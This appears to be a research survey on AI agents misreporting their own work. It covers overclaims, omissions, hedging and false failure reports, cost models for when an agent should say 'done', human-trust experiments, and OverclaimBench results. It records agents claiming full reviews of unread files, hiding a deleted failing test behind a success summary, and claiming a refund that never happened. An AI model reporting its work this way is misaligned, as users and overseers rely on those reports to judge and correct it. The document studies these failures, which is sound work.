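# Overclaiming and Underclaiming in AI Agents' Reports of Their Own Work

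## Agent reports and the ways they can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system, so that it can carry out tasks. A user might ask it to fix a bug or refund a ticket. The agent works for a few minutes or a few hours and then writes the user a message about how the work went. In that message, the agent may claim a success that did not happen, or it may doubt, hedge or deny a real one. AI companies have begun to train models against false claims of success, and it isn't obvious how this affects the opposite error.

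### The agent, its transcript and its last message

Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the user's request to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool call, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". No step in the loop Bolin describes checks that message against the files on the disk.

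Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including the tool calls, the model's reasoning and the intermediate results. A typical entry is a command to print a file, followed by the file's contents. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A grader is the program, person or other model that scores the agent in testing or training. Some graders check the outcome, some check the transcript, and a careless one may rely on the agent's final message.

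Users often have only an agent's report to judge its work by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as pursuing goals with much less human oversight than earlier systems, which is a large part of their appeal. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers hand off a task and come back to a report. That report is often the only account they read before accepting the work, and it may also be all that a later agent has to go on when it resumes the job. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this reliance on the report in its definitions, treating the transcript as a black box to the user, who must judge by the final report alone.

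Many users can open the transcript to check an agent's report, but mostly they save effort by checking less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents heavily and found that they settled for efficient oversight over perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Users were more careful when the tools were new. One of the people behind the 2025 launch of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recalled to Willison reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refusing.

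### Four cases, and some that don't fit

If a task either succeeds or fails, and the agent reports either success or failure, there are four possibilities.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | Accurate report of success | Spurious failure report (an underclaim) |
| Task failed | False success (usually an overclaim) | Admission |

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives clear examples of the bottom row from simulated customer service. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to the customer's card, but the database had no record of it. Other agents admitted failure by writing that they were unable to make the change or by passing the customer to a human.

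Researchers pay less attention to underclaiming, where an agent does the work and then says it didn't, partly because of how they build their tests. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed tasks only. Guo and colleagues gave agents jobs that could not be done as asked, with broken tools or missing files. Neither design can catch this kind of false report.

An overclaim is a report that goes beyond the agent's own record, whether or not it turns out to be false, which is why the table includes the word "usually". Suppose an agent runs every test it has, sees them all pass and reports the bug fixed, but the bug survives on a customer's machine with an unusual setup. The report was wrong, but it wasn't an overclaim because the record supported it. If an agent edits one line, runs nothing and writes "fixed and tested", it has overclaimed even if the fix works. Yang and colleagues similarly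 count a claim as unfaithful when the evidence contradicts it or when its scope or certainty exceeds what the records establish. An underclaim reports less success or less certainty than the evidence supports, and its extreme form is a spurious failure report.

Some reports don't fit any cell in the table. An omission leaves out a known gap without stating anything false. In one of Guo and colleagues' set-ups, the agent must answer a question from a file it cannot open, and a readable file with a similar name is in the same folder. Many agents answered from the substitute and never mentioned the switch. Everything in such an answer might be true of the file the agent used. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts both omissions and overclaims as "misleading", because they leave the user with the same false impression.

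Vague hedging is harder to classify. "This should work in most cases" includes a caveat (a qualification attached to a claim) but gives the user nothing to check. A caveat is excessive when it would not change what a reasonable user does. Finally, an agent can abstain, giving no verdict. Abstaining is right when the agent has no evidence, but it is an underclaim when the evidence is in the transcript.

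### One task, six messages

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session that shows how fine these distinctions can be. A user wanted a set of software tests converted to a new way of saving work. The agent converted sixteen tests in one file and deleted another that kept failing. Its reasoning mentions the deletion. Its summary has the heading "Integration Tests Converted" with a green check mark, and correctly states that it converted sixteen tests in that file.

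Take a simplified version. The user asks for 17 conversions. Sixteen tests convert and pass, one keeps failing, and the agent deletes it. The transcript holds the failed runs and the deletion. The agent could now send any of these:

1. "All 17 tests are converted and passing." This is an overclaim. For one test, the record shows a deletion and no working conversion.
2. "I converted 16 tests and the suite passes." This is an omission. Both statements are true, and a user who never counted the tests cannot tell that one is gone, or that the suite passes because it is gone.
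3. "I converted 16 of the 17 tests. The last one kept failing, so I deleted it. You may want it back." This is an admission, and it keeps the credit for the sixteen.
4. "I've updated the tests, though some may need further attention." This is vague hedging. It undersells sixteen good conversions and still hides the deletion.
5. "I can't say whether the conversion worked." This is an abstention, and here also an underclaim, because the agent ran the tests and has the results. If it had been unable to run them, the same sentence would be fair.
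6. "The conversion failed. Please treat none of the tests as converted." This is an underclaim, and for sixteen of the tests it amounts to a spurious failure report.

The message that writes off all the work exposes a weakness in the four-case table. The user asked for 17 tests and got 16, so an all-or-nothing grader marks the task as failed, and then "the conversion failed" counts as an admission. It lands in the same cell as the careful message that names the deleted test. (A spurious failure report that even this grader would catch needs all 17 tests to pass and the agent to say that one didn't.)

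For partly finished work, someone has to check the report claim by claim. Yang and colleagues propose testing the scoring by writing an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work, then checking whether they receive different scores. They include the over-hedged report because rewarding only the absence of false claims favors omission. In one of their cases, an agent listed seven places where it said it had added a tooltip, and one was wrong. Withdrawing the whole list would have removed the error along with the six correct entries.

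### Claims about actions and claims about outcomes

Claims about what an agent did, such as "I read every file", need different evidence from claims about the state of the world afterwards, such as "The bug is fixed".

A complete transcript settles whether an agent did what it says it did. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review folders of documents or code, then searched the tool output for text from each file. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if the output contained a single line found nowhere else in the folder. If an agent failed even this standard and still wrote that it had read everything, its claim was inconsistent with the transcript, however good the review was. The method works only if the transcript is complete. Some agents delegate reading to subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the job, so the researchers also had to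 collect the subagents' transcripts before judging any agent's claim.

Claims about outcomes are harder to check than claims about actions. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues analyse, a user's program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine meant to run the database commands skipped anything that began with a comment, and every command began with one. The agent had added the code, so a check of its actions alone would have passed the report. The outcome claim was shown to be false only when the user restarted the server, just as the airline refund was shown not to exist only when someone looked at the database.

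Test results fall somewhere between. The transcript shows what a check printed, but the agent still has to interpret it. Another agent in the same collection ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line that began "Checked 236 files", and reported "All clean." The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. In a third case, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest the agent might have written that initialization with the stand-in had completed in 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real application remained to be checked. Reporting the action and leaving the outcome open is not excessive caution, since the user then knows exactly what to try next.

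### Dishonest, mistaken and badly calibrated

Nothing so far has depended on whether the agent meant to mislead, but sometimes there is evidence about that. The agent that deleted the failing test mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before it wrote its cheerful summary. The agent with the database tables shows no sign of having noticed the fault until the user came back. Both overclaimed, but they probably need different remedies. More testing would have helped with the database, but not with the deleted test, because that agent already had the information and left it out.

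In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish accuracy from honesty. A model is accurate if what it believes is true and honest if what it states matches what it believes, so it can be honest and wrong. It lies when it states something it doesn't believe and intends the listener to accept it. To find out what a model "believes", they ask it the same factual question several times in a neutral way and look for a consistent answer, then compare that answer with what the model states under pressure.

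This works for questions such as the US poverty rate in a given year, but it is less clear how to do it for an agent's view of its own work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents handling email and files, uses words like "believed" only as shorthand for observable behavior and self-reports, which seems the safest convention. Even Guo and colleagues, who use the word "deception", define it as a report that looks more successful than the transcript, with no test of intent.

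An honest report can also be wrong because the agent is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent writes "90% sure this works" after each of ten tasks, and gives the same estimate however anyone asks, but only six of the ten work. The agent has reported its estimate faithfully, but the estimate is too high. If it wrote "50% sure" and nine worked, it would be underclaiming just as honestly.

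Good calibration is not enough for the user, who also needs discrimination, meaning reports that differ between the tasks that worked and the tasks that didn't. An agent that succeeds at seven tasks in ten and writes "70% sure" after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user tell which three failed.

### More cautious or better informed

In the earlier example of ten tasks, seven of which work, an agent that says "done" every time makes three false claims. If a company trains it until it makes no false claims of success, the agent may have changed in either of two ways. It may now say "done" for exactly the seven tasks that worked and admit that the other three did not. Or it may only have raised its reporting threshold, the probability of success above which it says "done". In that case, it might say "done" for four of the tasks that worked and call the remaining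 six incomplete, three of them wrongly.

Honesty scores can have the same flaw. Ren and colleagues record evasive answers separately and do not count them as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. Anthropic warns in its guide that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" and recommends testing cases where a behavior should not occur as well as cases where it should.

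False claims can also become rarer for a third reason, because the agent gets better at the work and has fewer failures to misreport. Smyth and colleagues call for comparing final reports with trustworthy evidence from the full transcript, so that researchers can separate more accurate claims from better execution. The comparison would have to include successful tasks too, because otherwise an agent that had only become less likely to claim success would seem more accurate. The central question about training against false claims of success is whether it teaches agents to tell their successes from their failures or only makes them claim success less often.

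## What false success and false failure cost the person who delegates

An agent that says "done" less often may save or waste its user's time, depending on how much harm a hidden failure does, how long a check takes and how often the agent fails. Rough figures for all three are enough to work out how sure an agent should be before it claims success.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose an agent finishes a task and puts its probability of success at p. If it says "done", the user moves on. If the work has in fact failed, the user builds on top of the fault, and someone later has to trace it back. Let L be the extra cost of discovering a failure late instead of at once. The expected cost of saying "done" is then (1 − p) × L. If the agent asks for a check instead, the user spends C on checking. Assume for now that checks find every failure, so that asking for one costs C and nothing more. Saying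 "done" is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < C, which rearranges to p > 1 − C/L.

The best reporting threshold is therefore 1 − C/L, where C is the time a check takes and L is the time lost to a hidden failure. If a check takes 20 minutes and a hidden failure wastes 300, the threshold is about 0.93, so an agent that is 90% sure should still ask for a check. If a hidden failure wastes only 40 minutes, perhaps because the user would run into it the same afternoon, the threshold drops to 0.5. If it wastes less time than the check takes, asking is never worthwhile.

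Training leaves an agent with some threshold of confidence for reporting success, whether or not anyone chose it, but no single threshold suits all of a user's tasks. An agent that is 80% sure it has corrected a typo on a draft web page can reasonably say "done", but it should not say so if it is 80% sure it has moved a customer database. The user usually knows the stakes better than the agent, so it may be better for the agent to state its probability and let the user decide whether that is high enough.

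Real checks also miss some failures. If a check finds only a fraction q of them, the threshold becomes 1 − C/(qL), so a check that finds half lowers it from 0.93 to 0.87. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. No task fully succeeded, because the bugs were in the program's logic and internal state, and the output didn't show where they were. Asking such a user to check the work achieves little unless the agent also points to the doubtful part.

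### A hundred tasks

Suppose 30 of 100 tasks fail, and each check still takes 20 minutes and each hidden failure 300. If the agent always says "done", its user loses 9,000 minutes to 30 hidden failures. If it flags everything for checking, the user spends 2,000 minutes on checks. If it flags 90% of the failures and 20% of the successes, the user spends 820 minutes on 27 + 14 = 41 checks and loses 900 minutes to three hidden failures, for a total of 1,720.

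Now suppose the agent gets better at the work and only 5 tasks in 100 fail.

| Agent | Minutes lost, 30 failures | Minutes lost, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "done" | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Flags every task | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flags 90% of failures and 20% of successes | 1,720 | 620 |

Flagging everything is now worse than flagging nothing. The two policies break even at a failure rate of C/L, which here is one task in fifteen. The selective agent had only a small advantage over the agent that flags everything, but it now saves more than two thirds of the time.

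An agent's hit rate is the share of failures it flags, here 90%, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successes it flags, here 20%. How far the user should believe a given warning also depends on how often the agent fails. If 30 of 100 tasks fail, 27 of the 41 warnings are real, or about 66%. If only 5 fail, an average of 4.5 out of 23.5 are real, or about 19%. The agent's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, but a user who counts false warnings would think it had become quicker to warn.

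The same thing happens with measured rates. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six language models to review short programs, and to explain and fix any they rejected. Farrag checked the programs' labels against the written requirements. By those labels, the models rejected 5.9% of sound programs and passed 0.8% of buggy ones. At those rates, about 5 of 15 rejections are false if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, and about 4 of 34 are false if 30 are buggy.

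Farrag's work also shows how easily a test can overstate false alarms. The models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original benchmark's scoring. But the released code for one set of tests never ran its checks, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit, so some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

### Fewer warnings or better ones

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve can show the difference between an agent that has moved its threshold for flagging tasks and one that has become better at telling failures from successes. If the agent flags a task whenever its doubt passes a threshold, lowering that threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

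An agent that flagged tasks at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its curve would be a straight diagonal. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the better the agent distinguishes failures from successes. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the chance that the agent is less confident in a randomly chosen failure than in a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

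*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment with an automated aid for spotting mines, varied only the aid's threshold for raising an alarm. In one setting, the aid raised a false alarm on 12% of the trials without a mine and caught 78% of the mines. In the other, it raised a false alarm on 24% and caught 90%. In both settings, the aid was right on 83% of trials and its d′, a standard measure of discrimination calculated from the two rates, was 2.00.

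The selective agent in the 100-task example has a d′ of about 2.1. In the next table, d′ stays at that value while the threshold changes, then rises to 2.9. The table assumes that the agent's doubt follows one bell curve for successes and another of equal width for failures.

| Agent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Minutes lost, 30 failures | Minutes lost, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ 2.1, warns rarely | 68% | 5% | 3,358 | 643 |
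| d′ 2.1, as before | 90% | 20% | 1,720 | 620 |
| d′ 2.1, warns often | 97% | 40% | 1,412 | 902 |
| d′ 2.9, warns rarely | 90% | 5% | 1,510 | 335 |
| d′ 2.9, warns more | 98% | 20% | 1,048 | 508 |

Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% by having the agent warn less often nearly doubles the time lost when 30 tasks fail. Cutting them to 5% by making the agent better at telling failures from successes, with the hit rate still at 90%, saves time in both columns. The value of extra caution on its own depends on how common failures are. Going from 20% to 40% false alarms saves 308 minutes when failures are common and wastes 282 when they are rare.

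*Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) gives a real example of moving the threshold. It describes a team of code-checking agents that wrongly rejected 50% of good programs, often for missing safeguards that the programs didn't need in order to work. Relaxing the rules cut this to 20%, but the system then caught only 42% of bad programs. Under the invented figures used here, with 30 failures, the person delegating would lose about 5,750 minutes at that setting, more than three times as many as with the selective agent that has the same false-alarm rate.

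Models also differ a lot in how well they tell correct work from faulty work. Farrag cites a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, yet they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Counting only missed bugs would have made most of them look about equal.

### Sound work redone or thrown away

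So far, a false alarm has wasted only the time needed for one check. It can waste much more if the user believes it. Suppose that users of the selective agent skip the check and redo every flagged task, at 120 minutes each. The 27 real failures have to be redone anyway, so not checking them saves 540 minutes. But the 14 false alarms now waste 1,680 minutes instead of 280, and the total rises from 1,720 to 2,580 minutes.

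An agent needs different evidence to say "this failed" than to say "please check this." Let p be the probability that the work is correct. If the agent reports a failure and the user spends 120 minutes redoing the task, the expected waste is p × 120 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes a check takes only when p is below about 0.17. If a hidden failure would waste 300 minutes, the agent should say "failed" when p is below 0.17, say "done" when it is above 0.93, and ask for a check in between. An agent that has become wary of claiming success and writes "failed" whenever it is unsure needlessly wastes the user's time across most of that middle range.

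A false report of failure can also cause harm by leading someone to repeat an action. In the reverse of the airline case that Advani describes, an agent would pay the $686 refund but tell the customer that the payment failed. If the customer asked again and another agent paid again, the airline would lose $686 because of a report that seemed modest.

Redoing sound work can also break it. When the models in Farrag's study rejected correct programs, some of the edits they proposed introduced failures. Farrag also cites Mao and colleagues (2026), who found that agents in six kinds of task damaged work already verified as correct when told it was faulty. A user who passes a false failure report back to an agent and asks for a fix puts the agent in much the same situation.

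### Errors passed down a chain of agents

When the reader of a report is another agent, the report may go unchecked. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent typically accepts flawed input uncritically, where a human colleague might question a dubious result. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) says an agent may reject, revise or adopt a misleading message, and proposes measuring how each agent responds in order to predict what the whole system will do.

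An undetected error can affect several later steps before it becomes visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to their origins and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief about the state of the task and passed it to another agent, which acted on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) attributes such spread to agents reusing the same context in each round, until a single false statement becomes the group's consensus.

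A false success wastes more time when more stages depend on it. Suppose five agents work in sequence and each stage takes 60 minutes to redo. A hidden failure by the first agent spoils the four later stages, which adds 240 minutes to the 300 already lost to a false success and raises that agent's threshold from 0.93 to 0.96. False alarms also accumulate along the chain. If each agent has a false-alarm rate of 20% and their errors are independent, a system that stops at every warning will stop 67% of sound runs.

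If the system doesn't stop, it may carry on without the work flagged as failed. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system in which one agent hands out tasks to others, answered 81.6% of questions correctly when no subagent's task failed and 64.1% when at least one did. About 91% of the failures were faults in networks and providers' services, so these were real losses of work, but a coordinating agent that discards a sound result because of a false failure report also loses the work. The gap probably overstates the effect of losing work, since harder questions may need more subagents, which gives more chances for one to fail.

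*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a method that passes an estimate of error risk from agent to agent. In sequential systems, tracking the risk over several steps improved the AUROC for predicting which agents would err by 0.03, a small gain.

### When the alarm cries wolf

All the arithmetic above assumes a user who acts on every warning and trusts every "done", but people don't behave that way. Psychologists who study pilots and machine operators have measured how readily a person acts on an alarm, which they call "compliance", and how far the person relaxes when the alarm is silent, which they call "reliance". For an agent's user, compliance means checking when the agent asks for it, and reliance means moving on when the agent says "done".

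Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. Half of the 80 scored 30-second trials had a fault. One group had no help and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 faults but also on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect alarms were thus right on 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error theirs would make.

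The alarm prone to false alarms did more harm. Students who used it were worse at telling faults from normal trials (d′ of 2.04) than those with the miss-prone alarm (2.61) or no alarm at all (3.03). They took 1.69 seconds to respond to genuine alarms, against 0.37 with the miss-prone alarm. The researchers suggest that they were checking the gauge first. They also trusted the alarm less when it was silent. Even on trials when it stayed quiet and they had no reason to look at the gauge, they followed the target less well than students with a perfect alarm. Misses lowered reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance.

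The experiment doesn't justify having agents keep quiet. The students had the gauge in front of them and caught 95% of the faults that the miss-prone alarm missed, but someone who has delegated a task is usually looking at something else. Missed faults in the experiment also did no damage that grew with time. The groups had only eight students each (seven with the miss-prone alarm, after the researchers excluded one), and both alarms were very poor. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, which cites earlier work by Wickens and Dixon, an aid can be worse than no aid when its reliability is below about 70–75%.

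Later evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers in one of its experiments ignored warnings from both the more and the less reliable system. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible, and the many false alarms that result can erode operators' trust.

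Software developers complain about both errors. In the survey reported by *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem with AI review comments was incompleteness, which 54% of developers said occurred at least half the time. Comments that were too long or complex were reported by 53%, and too many comments by 39%. *ConceptRM* (2026) notes that senior developers spend considerable effort disproving false findings, while junior developers may accept them.

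### What a hedge does to its reader

Most agents report in sentences rather than alarms, and small changes in wording have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of the time with "I'm completely sure it's".

Making people trust an AI less helps them if the AI is often wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. When some of its answers began with "I'm not sure, but" or a similar phrase, people agreed with it 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% without hedges, and got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9%. They were also less inclined to use the system. People who had no AI got 74.2% right,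 about the same as those who saw the hedges.

This benefit depends on the AI being wrong often, so the same hedges could hurt users of a more reliable agent. People who saw these first-person hedges scored 3.0 points lower on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was right, and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. That is a net gain if the AI is right half the time. If it were right nine times in ten and people reacted in the same way, the hedges would lower their accuracy by about 2 points.

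Placing hedges more accurately can remove that trade-off. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces by following someone else's instructions. Only 36% of the placements were correct. Participants read the AI's message and said whether they would accept the move. For one group, the researchers hedged about half of the moves they knew were wrong and none of the others. For another, they used the model's own uncertainty to decide which moves to hedge.

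| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description plus hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

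Hedges on wrong moves worked about as well as letting people see the board. When the model's uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct, and acceptance of those correct moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. Hedges placed this way seem to have done worse than a plain description with no hedge, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants were judging recordings and had nothing of their own at stake.

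Models' unprompted hedges are also a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested how models answer questions, found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, for an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't reliably help them judge its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to hard medical questions, half of them wrong. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of made people agree with it more (73.0%, against 67.4% with no uncertainty shown). When each step of its reasoning was scored, people clicked on sources in 31.8% of cases instead of 55.7%. Neither display, nor a single score for the whole answer, significantly changed how many questions people got right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*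 (2026), which used an AI that was right 75% of the time, richer explanations changed how often people followed its advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. About two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct.

People can learn to correct for an AI that is consistently too sure or too modest. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's confidence in each of 50 answers, guessed whether the answer was right, and were told the result every time. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers well. People's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten when the AI was underconfident, and from 55% to 87% when it was overconfident. So users can partly correct for a badly placed threshold if the AI's confidence separates right from wrong answers and they get feedback. Feedback is harder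 to get with delegated work, because a user who believes a false "done" may not learn the truth for weeks, and one who throws away sound work may never learn that it was sound.

Apart from what people learn, they seem to benefit directly when a system is better at distinguishing its successes from its failures. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate. People over-relied and under-relied less on the one that better judged its own ability, although each round of the experiment had only eight participants.

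An adviser's abstentions affect people who consider themselves experts differently from other people. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a financial adviser that was always right. For some, it explained that it advised selectively, then showed "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, self-described experts accepted it more often if the adviser had abstained earlier (53.3%, against 38.2%). Everyone else accepted it slightly less often (68.1%, against 73.4%), but that difference was not statistically significant. An occasional "I can't say" may therefore put off an experienced developer less than a beginner. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to AI advice nearly eliminated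 people's own abstentions, even though the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy wasn't rewarded, people with the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it.

### When false success is the cheaper error

Whether false success or false failure is worse depends on how much time each one wastes. For a single task where a hidden failure wastes 300 minutes and a check takes 20, false success is fifteen times worse. In several common situations, the difference is smaller or false failure is worse.

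A false "done" does little harm when the failure is obvious, as when a program won't start and the user finds out within a minute. When work takes a long time to redo, wrongly reporting a failure can do more harm. If nobody can check the result and the user will redo whatever the agent calls a failure, "failed" is the better report only when p, the probability that the work succeeded, is below L/(L + R). Here L is the time lost to a false "done" and R is the time needed to redo the task. If L is 40 minutes and R is 120, the threshold is 0.25, so an agent that thinks it has a 40% chance of having succeeded should not report failure.

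The time lost also depends on how often each error occurs. If an agent fails 5 of 100 tasks but flags all 100, it raises 95 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, these waste 1,900 minutes, more than the 1,500 minutes that five hidden failures would waste at 300 minutes each.

False alarms can also cause the hidden failures that warnings are meant to prevent. Suppose the user of the selective agent tires of warnings and ignores half of them at random. With 5 failures, the total rises from 620 minutes to 1,060. Ignoring them is a mistake, because a warning is worth checking whenever its chance of being real exceeds C/L, or about 7% here, and 19% of these are real. But a person who has just made four pointless checks in a row is unlikely to do that calculation.

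False success also damages trust. After discovering a hidden failure, a user may start to check everything, which takes 2,000 minutes per 100 tasks and gives up most of the benefit of having reports. If a hidden failure would be catastrophic, the user should check everything from the start, however confident the agent is, because L is so large that the threshold approaches 1.

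## How often agents misreport their work, and in which direction

Published rates of misreporting range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because researchers measure them differently. Some count false reports among all of an agent's runs, others only among failed runs, and some give agents tasks that are bound to fail. Most look only for overclaims. Underclaims are much harder to find in the published figures, though one study's tables allow a rough count.

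### Reviews that skip files

OverclaimBench, released by Smyth and colleagues in September 2026, gives agents long, tedious but feasible work. The agent gets a folder and writes a one-page brief about it. Two of the folders hold 100 files each, one with a billing service's code and the other with a company's cloud infrastructure settings. The others hold 221 files of a payments service awaiting release, 240 mathematical proofs, and 519 documents from a software team's backlog. Every folder fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so lack of room doesn't explain the files they skip. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review and doesn't pressure it to claim anything.

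Under the lenient standard described earlier, OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appears in the tool output of the agent or a subagent. A keyword search that prints one such line is enough, but a listing that shows only the file's name doesn't count.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. For each of these incomplete runs, a judge model compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of untouched files. The agents explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues therefore call 80.4% of these reports misleading.

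Some claims were far from true. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them "in full". Claude Opus 5 skipped 46 of the 221 payments files but described its review as "not a sample". In another run, however, Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". Agents that had read less than a tenth of a folder claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

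The ranking of models depends on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 65.9% it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. When both are counted, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0%. All of those reports falsely claimed a full review, and in its other incomplete runs it said the review was incomplete.

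### What the skipped files contained

To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each folder. For example, the billing service stored full payment-card numbers, and the cloud settings included a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Before any agent started, the researchers listed every line needed to spot each defect. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it no longer did so after they fixed the defect.

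| What the agent did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted their review was incomplete did the worst reviews, partly because many of them were working on the proof task, where defects were hardest to find. But their users at least knew that more checking was needed. An agent that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as one that touched every file, and its user had no reason to look again. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose lines had all appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the rest.

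The one-line standard misses many exaggerations. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 agents touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of the lines and wrote that it had read all 240, which the standard counts as accurate. OverclaimBench also has no way of counting cases where an agent reads a proof but falsely claims to have checked it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof to sign off, some runs restated the faulty step in corrected form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

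### More readers, fewer false reports

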